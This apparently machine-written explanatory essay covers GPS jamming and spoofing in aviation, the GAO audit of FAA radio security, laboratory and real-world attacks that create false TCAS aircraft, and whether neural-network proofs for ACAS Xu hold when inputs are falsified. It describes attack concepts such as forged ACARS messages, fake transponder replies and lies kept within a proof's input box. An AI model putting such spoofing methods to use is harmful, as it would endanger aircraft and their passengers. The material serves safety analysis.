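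About eight minutes after take-off, a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet too high. A pilot replied that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. Controllers gave them headings, and the crew, who had requested a satellite-based approach, asked instead for one that uses a radio beam from the runway. Three other aircraft also lost GPS, and a controller asked for the jamming to stop.

At about 12:08 a.m., 31 miles from the airport, the crew reported that they could see the town of Ruidoso and continue visually. Controllers cleared them to do so, then let the military resume jamming, according to the AP report in ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The crew made no further radio calls. The aircraft descended to about 9,400 feet, then climbed before hitting the mountain at about 9,950 feet.

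Investigators have established that jamming disrupted the aircraft's GPS and that official notices had warned pilots to expect it. They have not determined why the aircraft hit the mountain or whether the loss of GPS contributed. ABC News reported that the final report is due in 2027. John Cox, a retired airline pilot who now runs a safety consultancy, told AP that "the loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane" and that there must be more to the story.

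Having few other ways to land may have influenced the crew's decision. The airport's automated weather station was out of service, and without a local altimeter setting, pilots are not allowed to fly either of the published instrument approaches to the runway the crew had requested. If the crew couldn't get one, the radio-beam approach was also unavailable, and they would have had to navigate visually through mountains at night. The preliminary report doesn't establish that this was the reason for their decision.

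### What GAO found

GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (21 September 2026), a review requested by Congress, examined how well the FAA has prepared for spoofing, jamming and other attacks on radio signals. GAO picked eight systems that depend on radio and compared the FAA's security work on them with federal guidance.

The audit concluded that the FAA had identified the threats but had not completed the necessary risk assessments or updated its security documents. According to passages WMAL quotes from the report, seven of the eight systems had no detailed assessment of their own because the FAA relied on a general one covering them all. A general assessment can establish that spoofing is dangerous, but the FAA needs to know how each system would fail before it can choose a backup. A system that uses GPS only for the time will fail differently from one that uses it for position.

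Bureaucracy Times also reports that the documents for four of the systems still cited a security standard replaced in 2021, and that five systems lacked some required protections. Those details would fit GAO's conclusion, but Bureaucracy Times is a much weaker source than GAO's own summary.

GAO also found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all of these threats in real time. Tools for continuous monitoring exist, but officials told GAO that they didn't have them, and cited tight budgets as a key reason. The FAA can therefore investigate only after someone reports a problem. This is a particular weakness against spoofing, because a false position may go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

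The FAA runs a network of ground stations that checks and corrects GPS, but according to Bureaucracy Times, the network can't detect spoofing. That is plausible, because the stations check the signals that reach them and wouldn't pick up a counterfeit signal aimed at aircraft hundreds of kilometres away.

GAO's other main concern was the text messages that pilots, controllers and airlines exchange. Besides CPDLC, they use ACARS, an older system for short messages between aircraft and the ground. GAO warns that outsiders could intercept or forge messages on both. Someone could, for example, send a fake message cancelling a flight's clearance.

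A forged cancellation before take-off would probably only delay the flight, since the crew would wait and ask what had happened. A forged instruction to change altitude during flight would be more dangerous. A controller with radar should see the aircraft leave its assigned altitude and call the crew by voice, but that takes time, and over an ocean there may be no radar. GAO says an attacker could send these forged messages, but doesn't say that anyone has sent one to a flight in service.

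The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they include continuous monitoring for interference and stronger authentication for both text systems. GAO asked the FAA to develop and carry out a plan for securing the text systems, which will probably take years because equipment on aircraft and on the ground has to change together. Senator Ron Wyden called the current systems "incredibly insecure" and blamed the FAA for not requiring airlines to use secure ones, according to Claims Journal.

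GAO also found that the FAA lacked procedures for sharing information with companies and other non-federal partners outside its formal working groups. This matters for spoofing because airlines often see it first, in their own flight data.

The audit gives good reason to think the FAA would be slow to notice a subtle attack, but it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is or how often one would succeed.

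### Why most flights still land safely

Crews and controllers usually cope. More than 800 flights are affected each day, so if even one in 10,000 crashed, there would be a crash about every 12 days, and nothing like that has happened. Airliners carry inertial navigation, controllers often have radar, and either side can call the other by voice. Carey reports in *FAA Releases Updated GPS Interference Guide* that the FAA updated its guide to GNSS interference in March, and Autonomy Global reports in *Jamming and/or Spoofing* that the new edition includes recommended responses for pilots.

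Small aircraft have fewer backups. Oslobođenje reports that Sam Rutherford, a former military helicopter pilot, was flying a four-seat aircraft from Saudi Arabia to Oman this year when its navigation system and autopilot stopped working. He first suspected a fault in the aircraft, but it was being jammed and spoofed at the same time. He landed safely using a magnetic compass and help from controllers. He told the BBC that the situation would have been completely different at night, in bad weather or with less fuel.

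The backups also take up people's time. In New Mexico, controllers had to give headings to the air ambulance while another aircraft needed help identifying a ground beacon. They could do that for a few aircraft, but if 100 lost GPS at once over a busy region, crews would compete for the same radio channels. The sensible response would be to let fewer aircraft in, which would keep them safe but cause long delays.

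### What a learned system would inherit

A learned system that reads ADS-B would receive the same false positions, with the same misleading accuracy ratings. These would do little harm to a flow planner like SMART but would matter much more to software that keeps aircraft five miles apart.

Suppose two aircraft are four nautical miles apart and a false position puts one of them six miles further away. The software calculates a gap of ten miles and does nothing. If both aircraft instead pick up the same counterfeit signals, they may broadcast the same position, and the software could order an urgent turn even though they are 50 kilometres apart.

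Hand-written software would make the same two mistakes, but an engineer can add a rule that discards any aircraft that appears to be flying at 108,000 kilometres an hour, and other people can read and test that rule. How a learned system handles such a jump depends on its training data, and neither obvious way of preparing that data is safe. If the developers remove spoofed flights as noise, the model never learns what spoofing looks like. If they keep those flights but don't label them, the model may learn to treat false positions as normal traffic. The Baltic had almost 60,000 cases in 2025, so anyone training a model on recordings from there would have to decide what to do with them.

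People also cope partly by using information that isn't in the data. Controllers in New Mexico knew the air ambulance needed headings because a pilot told them by radio. Software that reads only position reports would have missed that call. According to Ryan, the NTSB also found large gaps in the aircraft's ADS-B record, so such software might sometimes have had no current position for it.

Forged text instructions create a separate problem. Software that predicts an aircraft's path might use the clearances that controllers have sent to the crew. If the crew follows a forged instruction that never passed through the controllers' system, the prediction will be wrong even though every position report is correct. The error would be detectable only when the aircraft started to turn or climb, and near other traffic that might leave less than a minute to react.

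## False collision warnings in the cockpit

TCAS can detect a possible collision without GPS, so forged transponder replies threaten it more than false satellite positions do. It doesn't use machine learning, but it is the clearest case in aviation of people following instructions from a computer that depends on radio data.

### How TCAS chooses an instruction

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and times their replies. The distance to another aircraft is R = c(T − d)/2, where T is the time between query and reply, d is the fixed delay before a transponder answers, and c is the speed of light. TCAS uses an antenna to estimate the direction of the reply. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, so TCAS depends on that aircraft to report it correctly.

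TCAS estimates the time to closest approach from the distance and closing speed, but a time limit alone would miss aircraft that are drifting together slowly. Two aircraft one nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots are still three minutes from meeting. TCAS also reacts to any aircraft closer than a set distance, between 0.2 and 1.1 nautical miles depending on altitude. It makes a similar pair of checks on height and issues an instruction only if the horizontal and vertical checks both indicate danger, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024).

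TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by predicting how much vertical distance each would produce. It aims for at least 300 to 700 feet, and if both directions would achieve that, it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that they don't pick the same direction. The climb or descent is usually at 1,500 feet a minute, and pilots must react within five seconds. If the instruction comes 25 seconds before closest approach, a pilot who takes the full five seconds to react has 20 seconds left to move the aircraft, enough for about 500 feet.

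An FAA booklet on SKYbrary estimates that TCAS reduces the number of near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. But this benefit depends on pilots following its instructions. Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin*, described five real events in which poor responses to TCAS reduced safety. Shortly afterwards, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The crew of a DHL cargo aircraft had followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The crew of a Russian airliner had received a TCAS instruction to climb but followed a controller's instruction to descend. According to FlightGlobal, both crews were following their own countries' standard procedures.

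According to Flight International, the accident investigators concluded that the only procedure TCAS allows after an instruction is to follow it. ICAO (2002) likewise cited training objectives under which pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot has finished. These rules work well when the other aircraft exists, but when it doesn't, they stop the controller, the only person with a radar picture, from overruling the mistake.

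### The laboratory attack and the official response

Researchers had long suspected that someone could create a false aircraft on TCAS, but the distance measurement made this difficult. Each microsecond of error in the timing of a forged reply moves the false aircraft by 150 metres. In *On a Collision Course* (2024), Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues overcame that problem and demonstrated the first working attacks on certified TCAS equipment.

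In 25 runs, the researchers made a false aircraft approach the TCAS equipment from 12 nautical miles away. The display typically showed it within about 125 metres of the intended distance. TCAS issued a traffic warning when the false aircraft was about 1,500 metres away and an instruction at about 800 metres. In 200 further trials with a false aircraft already close by, the instruction came within 20 seconds. In every attempt, a forged ground-station message also stopped TCAS from issuing instructions, leaving only traffic warnings.

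They ran all these tests in a shielded enclosure, with simulated flight data and no other traffic on the radio channel. Outside, an attacker would need a powerful transmitter, a way to filter out signals from other aircraft, and the target's precise location. The false-aircraft attack also worked only within about 4.2 kilometres. Longo and colleagues estimated that it would succeed about 80% of the time against an aircraft cruising at 950 kilometres an hour, which covers that distance in 16 seconds. That example is unrealistic for a transmitter on the ground, because airliners usually cruise about ten kilometres up, beyond the attack's range. Flights near airports are more exposed because they are lower and slower.

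In *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the severity of the false-aircraft flaw at 6.1 out of 10 and the blocked-instruction flaw at 8.2. A newer version of the scoring system gives 6.0 and 7.1. The scores don't estimate how likely an attack is, but CISA judged both flaws "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting" and knew of no case in which anyone had done so.

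CISA also called both attacks highly complex, but it assumed low complexity when it scored the blocking of instructions. Longo and colleagues likewise thought that an attacker with limited expertise could block instructions. CISA's reassurance is therefore more convincing for false aircraft than for blocked instructions.

Airlines can stop attackers from blocking TCAS instructions by installing a newer transponder or replacing TCAS with ACAS X, but CISA had no fix for false aircraft. ACAS X doesn't appear to solve that problem. Longo and colleagues cite simulations in which attacks on ACAS X had a theoretical success rate of 44% to 79% and moved the aircraft by an average of 590 feet. A neural-network version of ACAS Xu would have the same problem if it received the same false data.

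About 30,000 aircraft worldwide carry TCAS, by Suchy's count, and Longo and colleagues expect it to remain in use for decades. The manufacturers who responded to the researchers accepted the findings but saw no need to act themselves, because the flaws affect any equipment that meets the standard. One company can't fix a shared standard, so the problem falls to international bodies, which tend to move slowly.

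### Reagan National, March 2025

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after CISA published its advisory, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about an aircraft that nobody could see. The alerts lasted from just after 6 a.m. to just after 9 a.m. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) identified ten affected aircraft from radio recordings and tracking data. Eight received instructions and two received only traffic warnings. A Reuters report carried by Air Freight News puts the total at a dozen or more.

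Crews received instructions to descend, some at only about 1,200 feet. An aircraft descending from there at 1,500 feet a minute would reach the ground in 48 seconds. Three crews broke off their landings.

At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone technology in the radio band that TCAS uses, despite earlier FAA warnings. Chris Rocheleau, then the FAA's acting head, replied, "Yes, sir, that's correct", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* (2025). The aviation magazine Flying reported that the Secret Service denied testing any drone systems in the capital region on the day of the alerts.

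According to a letter from two senior House Democrats, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), the FAA told congressional staff that its analysis of radio signals traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. It also said the Secret Service had operated the system outside agreed limits without notifying the FAA. Larsen and Thompson asked whether the Secret Service had been testing the system or responding to a possible drone threat. If it was responding to a threat, its denial that it was testing could be literally true. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service, told congressional staff that it had opened an internal investigation.

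"Interference" doesn't fully explain what TCAS received. Random noise would more likely drown out real replies than produce a consistent false aircraft, yet 106 of the 110 messages that the affected aircraft broadcast about the intruder placed it at 2,300 feet. Aireon (2025), a company that tracks aircraft by satellite, ruled out common TCAS errors but couldn't tell whether the source was airborne or a transmitter on the ground "used for testing or spoofing".

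Longo and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that the warnings were caused by a ground transmitter that falsified its distance. Pilots saw no other aircraft despite visibility of at least three miles, and controllers saw none on radar. The measured distances also didn't point to a single location, as they would have if a stationary transmitter had not falsified its distance. The researchers then produced a similar effect in a shielded enclosure, using a simpler method than the 2024 attack.

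They estimated that the transmitter was about 900 metres from the centre of a restricted zone in Washington, which fits the FAA's account. However, they knew of that account when they wrote, and their method assumes a single, stationary transmitter. The 94.1% likelihood they report for the restricted zone is relative to the best-fitting location, not the probability that the transmitter was there.

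Longo and colleagues present the incident as evidence of a cyberattack on TCAS, but accept that locating a transmitter doesn't show who operated it or why. A government counter-drone system could explain the same data without a hostile attacker. They suggest that such a system might create false aircraft to keep real ones out of protected airspace, but no official appears to have confirmed that this happened here. When they wrote, neither the FAA nor the NTSB had published an explanation.

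A radio source seems to have triggered false collision instructions on airliners in service. Although nobody has confirmed a malicious attack, this weakens CISA's suggestion that the problem would probably stay in the laboratory. Government equipment may also cause more trouble in future. sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) reports that the British regulator has seen a "dramatic increase" in jamming by the military and police, mainly because of drones. Jamming is more likely to hide real aircraft than to create false ones, but it requires the same coordination that seems to have failed in Washington.

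### How pilots responded in a simulator

*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested how 30 Airbus A320 pilots responded to three kinds of attack. After a practice flight, each pilot flew three flights of about half an hour, with a different attack on each. The pilots knew the study concerned cyberattacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

| Attack | Initial response | What followed |
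|---|---|---|
| Up to ten false aircraft on TCAS | 29 pilots obeyed the instructions while TCAS was fully on | 15 left TCAS on traffic warnings only, 11 switched it off and 4 left it fully on |
| False terrain alarm just before landing | 20 broke off the landing and 10 landed | On the second approach, 11 switched the alarm off, 8 landed with it on and 1 broke off again |
| False landing beam, guiding aircraft too far along the runway | 26 broke off the landing and 4 corrected by eye and landed | The 26 turned to other ways of approaching the runway |

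Pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 false TCAS instructions before they turned the system down. Most had realised that the alerts were false, because the other aircraft behaved oddly, controllers couldn't see it, or the alerts came too often (some pilots said they normally received at most one instruction a year). There was no checklist for false TCAS alerts, so the pilots improvised. Six made extra manoeuvres to avoid the false traffic, and two returned to the airport they had left. Three of the four who left TCAS fully on also suspected that the alerts were false, but thought it too risky to turn it down.

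Twenty-eight of the 30 pilots felt that the TCAS attack had made the flight less safe or potentially less safe. They worried about distraction, injuries in the cabin and a chain of alerts, in which one crew's manoeuvre sets off a warning in a nearby aircraft.

The false landing beam caused less alarm but was hard to identify quickly. Pilots who broke off their first approach did so at an average of 930 feet, about a mile from touchdown. No warning sounded, and many recognised the problem only when they saw the lights beside the runway. In thick cloud, they might have noticed later.

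Each pilot flew alone, on a simulator that ran on gaming computers. A real airliner has a second pilot, who could question the controller while the first flew. Eight of the 30 participants felt heavily limited by the set-up, and 18 felt somewhat limited. Everyone also faced the attacks in the same order, so suspicion from one flight could have carried over to the next. All 30 said they would respond to the TCAS attack in the same way in a real aircraft, though they were talking to the person who had run the experiment. The exact percentages may not hold in real flights, but many pilots would probably eventually turn down a system that kept giving false orders.

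### When to obey a doubtful alert

Suppose p is the probability that an alert is genuine, H is the expected harm from ignoring a genuine alert, and F is the expected harm from obeying a false one. Obeying is better when pH > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + H). If ignoring a genuine alert is 100 times as harmful as obeying a false one, the pilot should obey whenever the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being genuine.

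A pilot's first alert will almost always pass that test. Aireon counted more than 5,000 TCAS instructions worldwide in February 2025, and there is no sign that more than a tiny fraction were caused by fake aircraft. A fifth alert in half an hour might not pass if neither the crew nor the controller can see the traffic. The harm from obeying also varies, since a sudden descent is more dangerous near the ground or above other traffic.

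A pilot who switches TCAS off will also miss any genuine alert later in the flight. If the FAA's estimate holds for that flight, the risk of a near mid-air collision becomes at least ten times as high. Setting the system to give only traffic warnings keeps some protection, but the crew must then work out for themselves whether to climb or descend. An attacker can therefore cause harm whether pilots keep obeying the alerts or stop.

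Teaching pilots to be more sceptical of collision warnings could make flying less safe. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA warns that a delayed or reluctant response could "significantly decrease or negate" the protection TCAS provides. Some of the pilots in the simulator study also worried that training for attacks might teach crews to distrust their instruments. Since genuine alerts are far more common than malicious ones, even a small increase in hesitation could cause more deaths than the training prevents.

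Repeated alerts also helped the simulator pilots recognise the attack, but most of the ten crews at Reagan National had only one or two to judge by. Controllers were better placed to see the pattern because they heard reports from successive crews and could check them against radar. They couldn't have helped a crew with 25 seconds to react, but they could have protected the crews behind it. Longo and colleagues calculate that data from the first two encounters, which came within 40 minutes of each other, would have narrowed the source to about 4.3 square kilometres. Telling later crews to expect false alerts would have made them more likely to ignore a real one. Sending them to a different approach, or holding them until someone had found the transmitter, would have caused delays but let them keep trusting TCAS.

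## ACAS Xu: a neural network for collision avoidance and what its proofs cover

TCAS follows hand-written rules, while the ACAS X family of systems meant to succeed it takes its advice from tables that a computer calculated in advance. The table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, was so large that researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. Those networks have since become one of the most popular test cases for software that proves facts about neural networks, so they are a good example for examining what a proof guarantees when someone falsifies the inputs.

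### How ACAS X calculates its advice

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations (states), the actions available in each, and the probability of each state that could come next. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the part of ACAS Xu that gives turning advice. Its states have seven variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The five actions are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

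Dynamic programming gives every action in every state a score by working backwards from the end of the encounter. In its standard form, the score is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward or penalty, P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and small for an alert.

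Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for a turn (the numbers are invented). If flying straight has a 2% chance of a near collision, it scores −20. If turning cuts the chance to 0.1%, it scores −2, so turning is better. With the intruder much further away, flying straight might have a 0.05% chance and score −0.5. Turning would lose at least 1 point, so the best advice is to do nothing. The penalties and probabilities determine when to alert, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

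In flight, the software picks the action with the highest score. Because sensors are imperfect, it considers several possible states sᵢ, gives each a weight bᵢ, and picks the action a that maximises Σ bᵢ Q(sᵢ, a). This helps against random noise but not against a spoofer, who can move all the possible states in the same direction.

### From gigabytes to megabytes

The raw table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues write that removing states where the scores changed smoothly made it 180 times smaller, leaving 120 million states with five scores each, or just over 2 gigabytes. They thought a version under 120 megabytes would fit older aircraft computers, which airlines and manufacturers like to keep because certifying new ones is slow and expensive. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the latest versions of one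 GE flight management computer have only 512 megabytes of memory.

A neural network that imitated the table needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five possible previous advisories. In 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the final networks had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table. They also gave slightly fewer alerts but reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

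Most states need no turn, so a network can be wrong about many of the dangerous ones and still have a high overall score. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the widely used prototype networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the right answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those that called for a turn. Part of this gap may come from comparing different versions of the tables. The five tables in this study hold about 90 million states each, or 450 million in total, while those that Julian and colleagues compressed held 120 million in total.

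There are now ways to shrink the tables without these errors. Boniol and colleagues merged repeated patterns in the tables into decision diagrams, which give exactly the same advice and take up about 12 megabytes in total. But the diagrams store only the best-scoring action, so they can't be used to combine scores when there are several intruders. Christensen and colleagues kept the networks and added a small table that corrects every grid point a network got wrong. They tested this on simplified systems, and the full specifications are up to 10,000 times larger. If exact compression works at full scale, there will be less reason to use a network alone.

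Research papers often call all of these systems "ACAS Xu", though their status differs a great deal.

| Version | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa, for airliners | Tables, climbs and descents | Standardised in 2018 |
| ACAS Xu, for drones | Tables, turns as well as climbs and descents | Standardised; flight-tested on a NASA aircraft in 2014 |
| The 45 ACAS Xu networks | Compressed copy of an early table | Research prototype |
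| HCAS and VCAS | Simplified open-source networks for turns and for climbs and descents | Research stand-ins |

RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)* (2018) covers the airliner version, and a separate standard, DO-386, covers ACAS Xu. ICAO accepts the airliner version as an alternative to the current TCAS. No aircraft in service appears to use the networks, so the failures described below are in research software.

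### Proving something about a network

Simulations can't rule out a bad output in a situation nobody simulated. Neural-network verification tries to rule out bad outputs by proving that the output meets a stated condition for every input within stated limits.

Take a tiny controller that orders a climb whenever this score is positive:

score = 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 2·max(0, x₂).

Each max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x₁ is between 1 and 1.2 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.4. Then x₁ − x₂ is between 0.6 and 1.0, so the first term is between 1.8 and 3.0. The second term subtracts between 0.4 and 0.8. The score is therefore between 1.0 and 2.6, which proves that the controller orders a climb for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

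In a deep network, this simple method usually gives bounds that are too loose to be useful, because it ignores how the terms depend on one another. An exact method must determine which ReLUs are on and which are off. For any fixed pattern, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem of proving properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. It also introduced a tool, called Reluplex, that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. To prove a property, the tool searches for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds.

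Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It lets a ReLU's input and output values be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it has repaired the same ReLU five times. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

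Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 prototype networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs. In these networks, the lowest score wins.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 |
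| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved on all 42 networks tested |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Advice is consistent in a particular region, such as a strong right turn for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | Each proved on 1 network |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted on 1 |

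The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table. Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. Boniol and colleagues later found that four of the ten properties fail somewhere in the tables themselves. Some of these failures are a matter of scope, since Katz and colleagues had checked six of the properties on only one network each. It remains unclear whether the table or the property should count as correct, and verification tools cannot determine this.

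### Faster tools, and some wrong answers

Property 1 alone took Reluplex about 110 hours. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports a time limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the same networks. These checks covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on one network. The best tools use graphics processors to calculate bounds layer by layer. The method is similar to the interval example, but it also tracks how the terms depend on one another. Where the bounds are too loose, the tools divide the problem into smaller parts.

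Verification tools can be wrong. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer on the main benchmarks that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases and had one such answer, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote the code. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that others can check, which would be very important for certification.

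Other researchers estimate how often a property fails instead of checking whether it ever does. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates property 2. This probability applies to ordinary traffic, not to inputs chosen by an attacker.

### Proofs about the aircraft as well as the network

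Each of the ten properties concerns one output of one network. A network could satisfy all of them and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of turns that each look reasonable. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the network together with the aircraft's motion, second by second.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions. They divided all near-collision states into about 1.3 million groups and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They kept only the earlier states in which the network would have commanded the turn that led to the collision, then repeated both steps. If a chain of these states reached back to ten nautical miles, the distance at which the system switches on, the aircraft could start that far apart and still collide.

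The analysis assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. These assumptions made the problem as easy as possible for the networks, but the search still found collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, a faster intruder was coming up behind a drone that was already moving out of its path, and the network turned the drone back into that path. The two aircraft would have missed each other without the collision avoidance system.

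Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second (about 590 to 710 knots), but few drones fly that fast. The proof covers a modified system that rounds its inputs before they reach the network. Bak and Tran found another collision at 964 feet a second.

Random testing would probably have missed that one. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft were at the same height. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was only 0.07, with none at drone speeds above 343 feet a second.

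Many closed-loop proofs cover only a fixed period, often measured in seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed that limit for VCAS, the simplified system for climbs and descents. They started from an existing proof that certain climbs and descents are always safe in a given state, then checked whether each network ever chose an action outside that safe set. If a network never does, the proof also covers that network, for flights of any length.

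Of eight networks checked against an intruder in level flight, two were safe and six had counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reversed a climb into a descent and caused a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples. The analysis left out "clear of conflict" advice, so it doesn't show that the networks always give an alert when they should.

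Closed-loop proofs also remain hard for other kinds of vehicle. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) notes that no tool had managed to verify a standard spacecraft-docking benchmark.

### What happens when the report is false

Suppose the true value of x₂ in the earlier two-input controller is 0.3, but an attacker makes the sensor report 2. With x₁ at 1, the first term falls to zero and the second subtracts 4, so the score is −4 and the controller doesn't order the climb. The proof is still correct, but it covers only reported values of x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.

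An attacker can also exploit a proof by keeping the false inputs inside the box it covers. Suppose x₂ is really 2, a state in which climbing would be dangerous, and the attacker makes the sensor report 0.3. The proof then guarantees that the controller will order a climb. Similarly, the proof of property 3 guarantees that the tested networks won't report "clear of conflict" when an intruder appears at the specified position ahead, even if an attacker faked the intruder.

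These proofs all relate reported inputs to outputs. They don't show that the reports are true, and a faster or more reliable verification tool wouldn't change that.

Researchers can respond by including sensor error in the proof. Instead of assuming that the report is correct, they assume it is within some distance e of the truth and prove that the action is safe for every report in that range. In the example, suppose the true x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the report can be wrong by up to e. The worst case is x₁ = 1 with a reported x₂ of 0.4 + e, which gives a score of

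3(0.6 − e) − 2(0.4 + e) = 1 − 5e.

This is positive when e is less than 0.2, so the proof covers any lie smaller than that. If the attacker can falsify both inputs, the worst score is 1 − 8e and the limit drops to 0.125. The lie that turned 0.3 into 2 was 1.7 in size.

More computing power cannot extend this proof to the larger lie, because the controller does stop climbing when x₂ is reported as 2. Designers could retrain it to climb at that value, but then it would also climb when x₂ really is 2. Without another source of information, a controller that ignores a large lie in one input must also ignore equally large real changes in that input.

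Katz and colleagues ran a version of this test on one ACAS Xu network. They took five arbitrary inputs and checked how far all the variables could shift together without changing the advice. For three inputs, the advice stayed the same for shifts of up to 0.1, the largest tested. For the other two, it stayed the same at 0.025 but could change at 0.05.

Katz and colleagues don't convert these numbers into feet. If they scaled each input to a range of one, as Julian and colleagues did in training, 0.025 corresponds to about 1,500 feet of distance and 9 degrees of direction, and 0.1 to about one nautical mile. These margins are generous for sensor noise, but they would not cover a GPS position that is off by three kilometres, and even the smaller ones apply only near the five inputs tested.

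Some closed-loop work includes sensor error. Bak and Tran describe an earlier method that could allow for sensor error, pilot delay and inexact turns, and that proved safety for the simplified HCAS networks. It took 227 hours of processor time, even though each aircraft had only one possible speed. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a method for blocking unsafe actions, assumes that the error in a neural network's estimate of the state stays within a known limit for every variable. Engineers measure that limit after training. If their measurements didn't include spoofing, a spoofed position can push the error past the limit, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

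### How ACAS X checks ADS-B reports

To justify a limit on sensor error, designers need a second measurement that the attacker doesn't control. ACAS X can get one the way TCAS does, by interrogating another aircraft's transponder and timing the reply.

Interrogating every aircraft would crowd the radio channel, so newer collision avoidance systems also listen to ADS-B. *TCAS II use of ADS-B surveillance data through hybrid surveillance* describes how they combine the two:

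1. When the system starts tracking an aircraft, it interrogates the transponder and compares the result with the ADS-B position.
2. If they agree, it follows the aircraft by its broadcasts alone.
3. When the aircraft becomes a near threat, the system starts interrogating it regularly and uses those measurements for warnings and instructions.

SAE's *Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* calls hybrid surveillance an integral part of both ACAS X standards. *Doc 9863. Edition 2*, an ICAO manual, adds that the system doesn't interrogate an aircraft if it isn't a near threat, its signal is weak and its ADS-B data is good enough. For closer traffic or poorer data, the system checks the position at the start and then at intervals.

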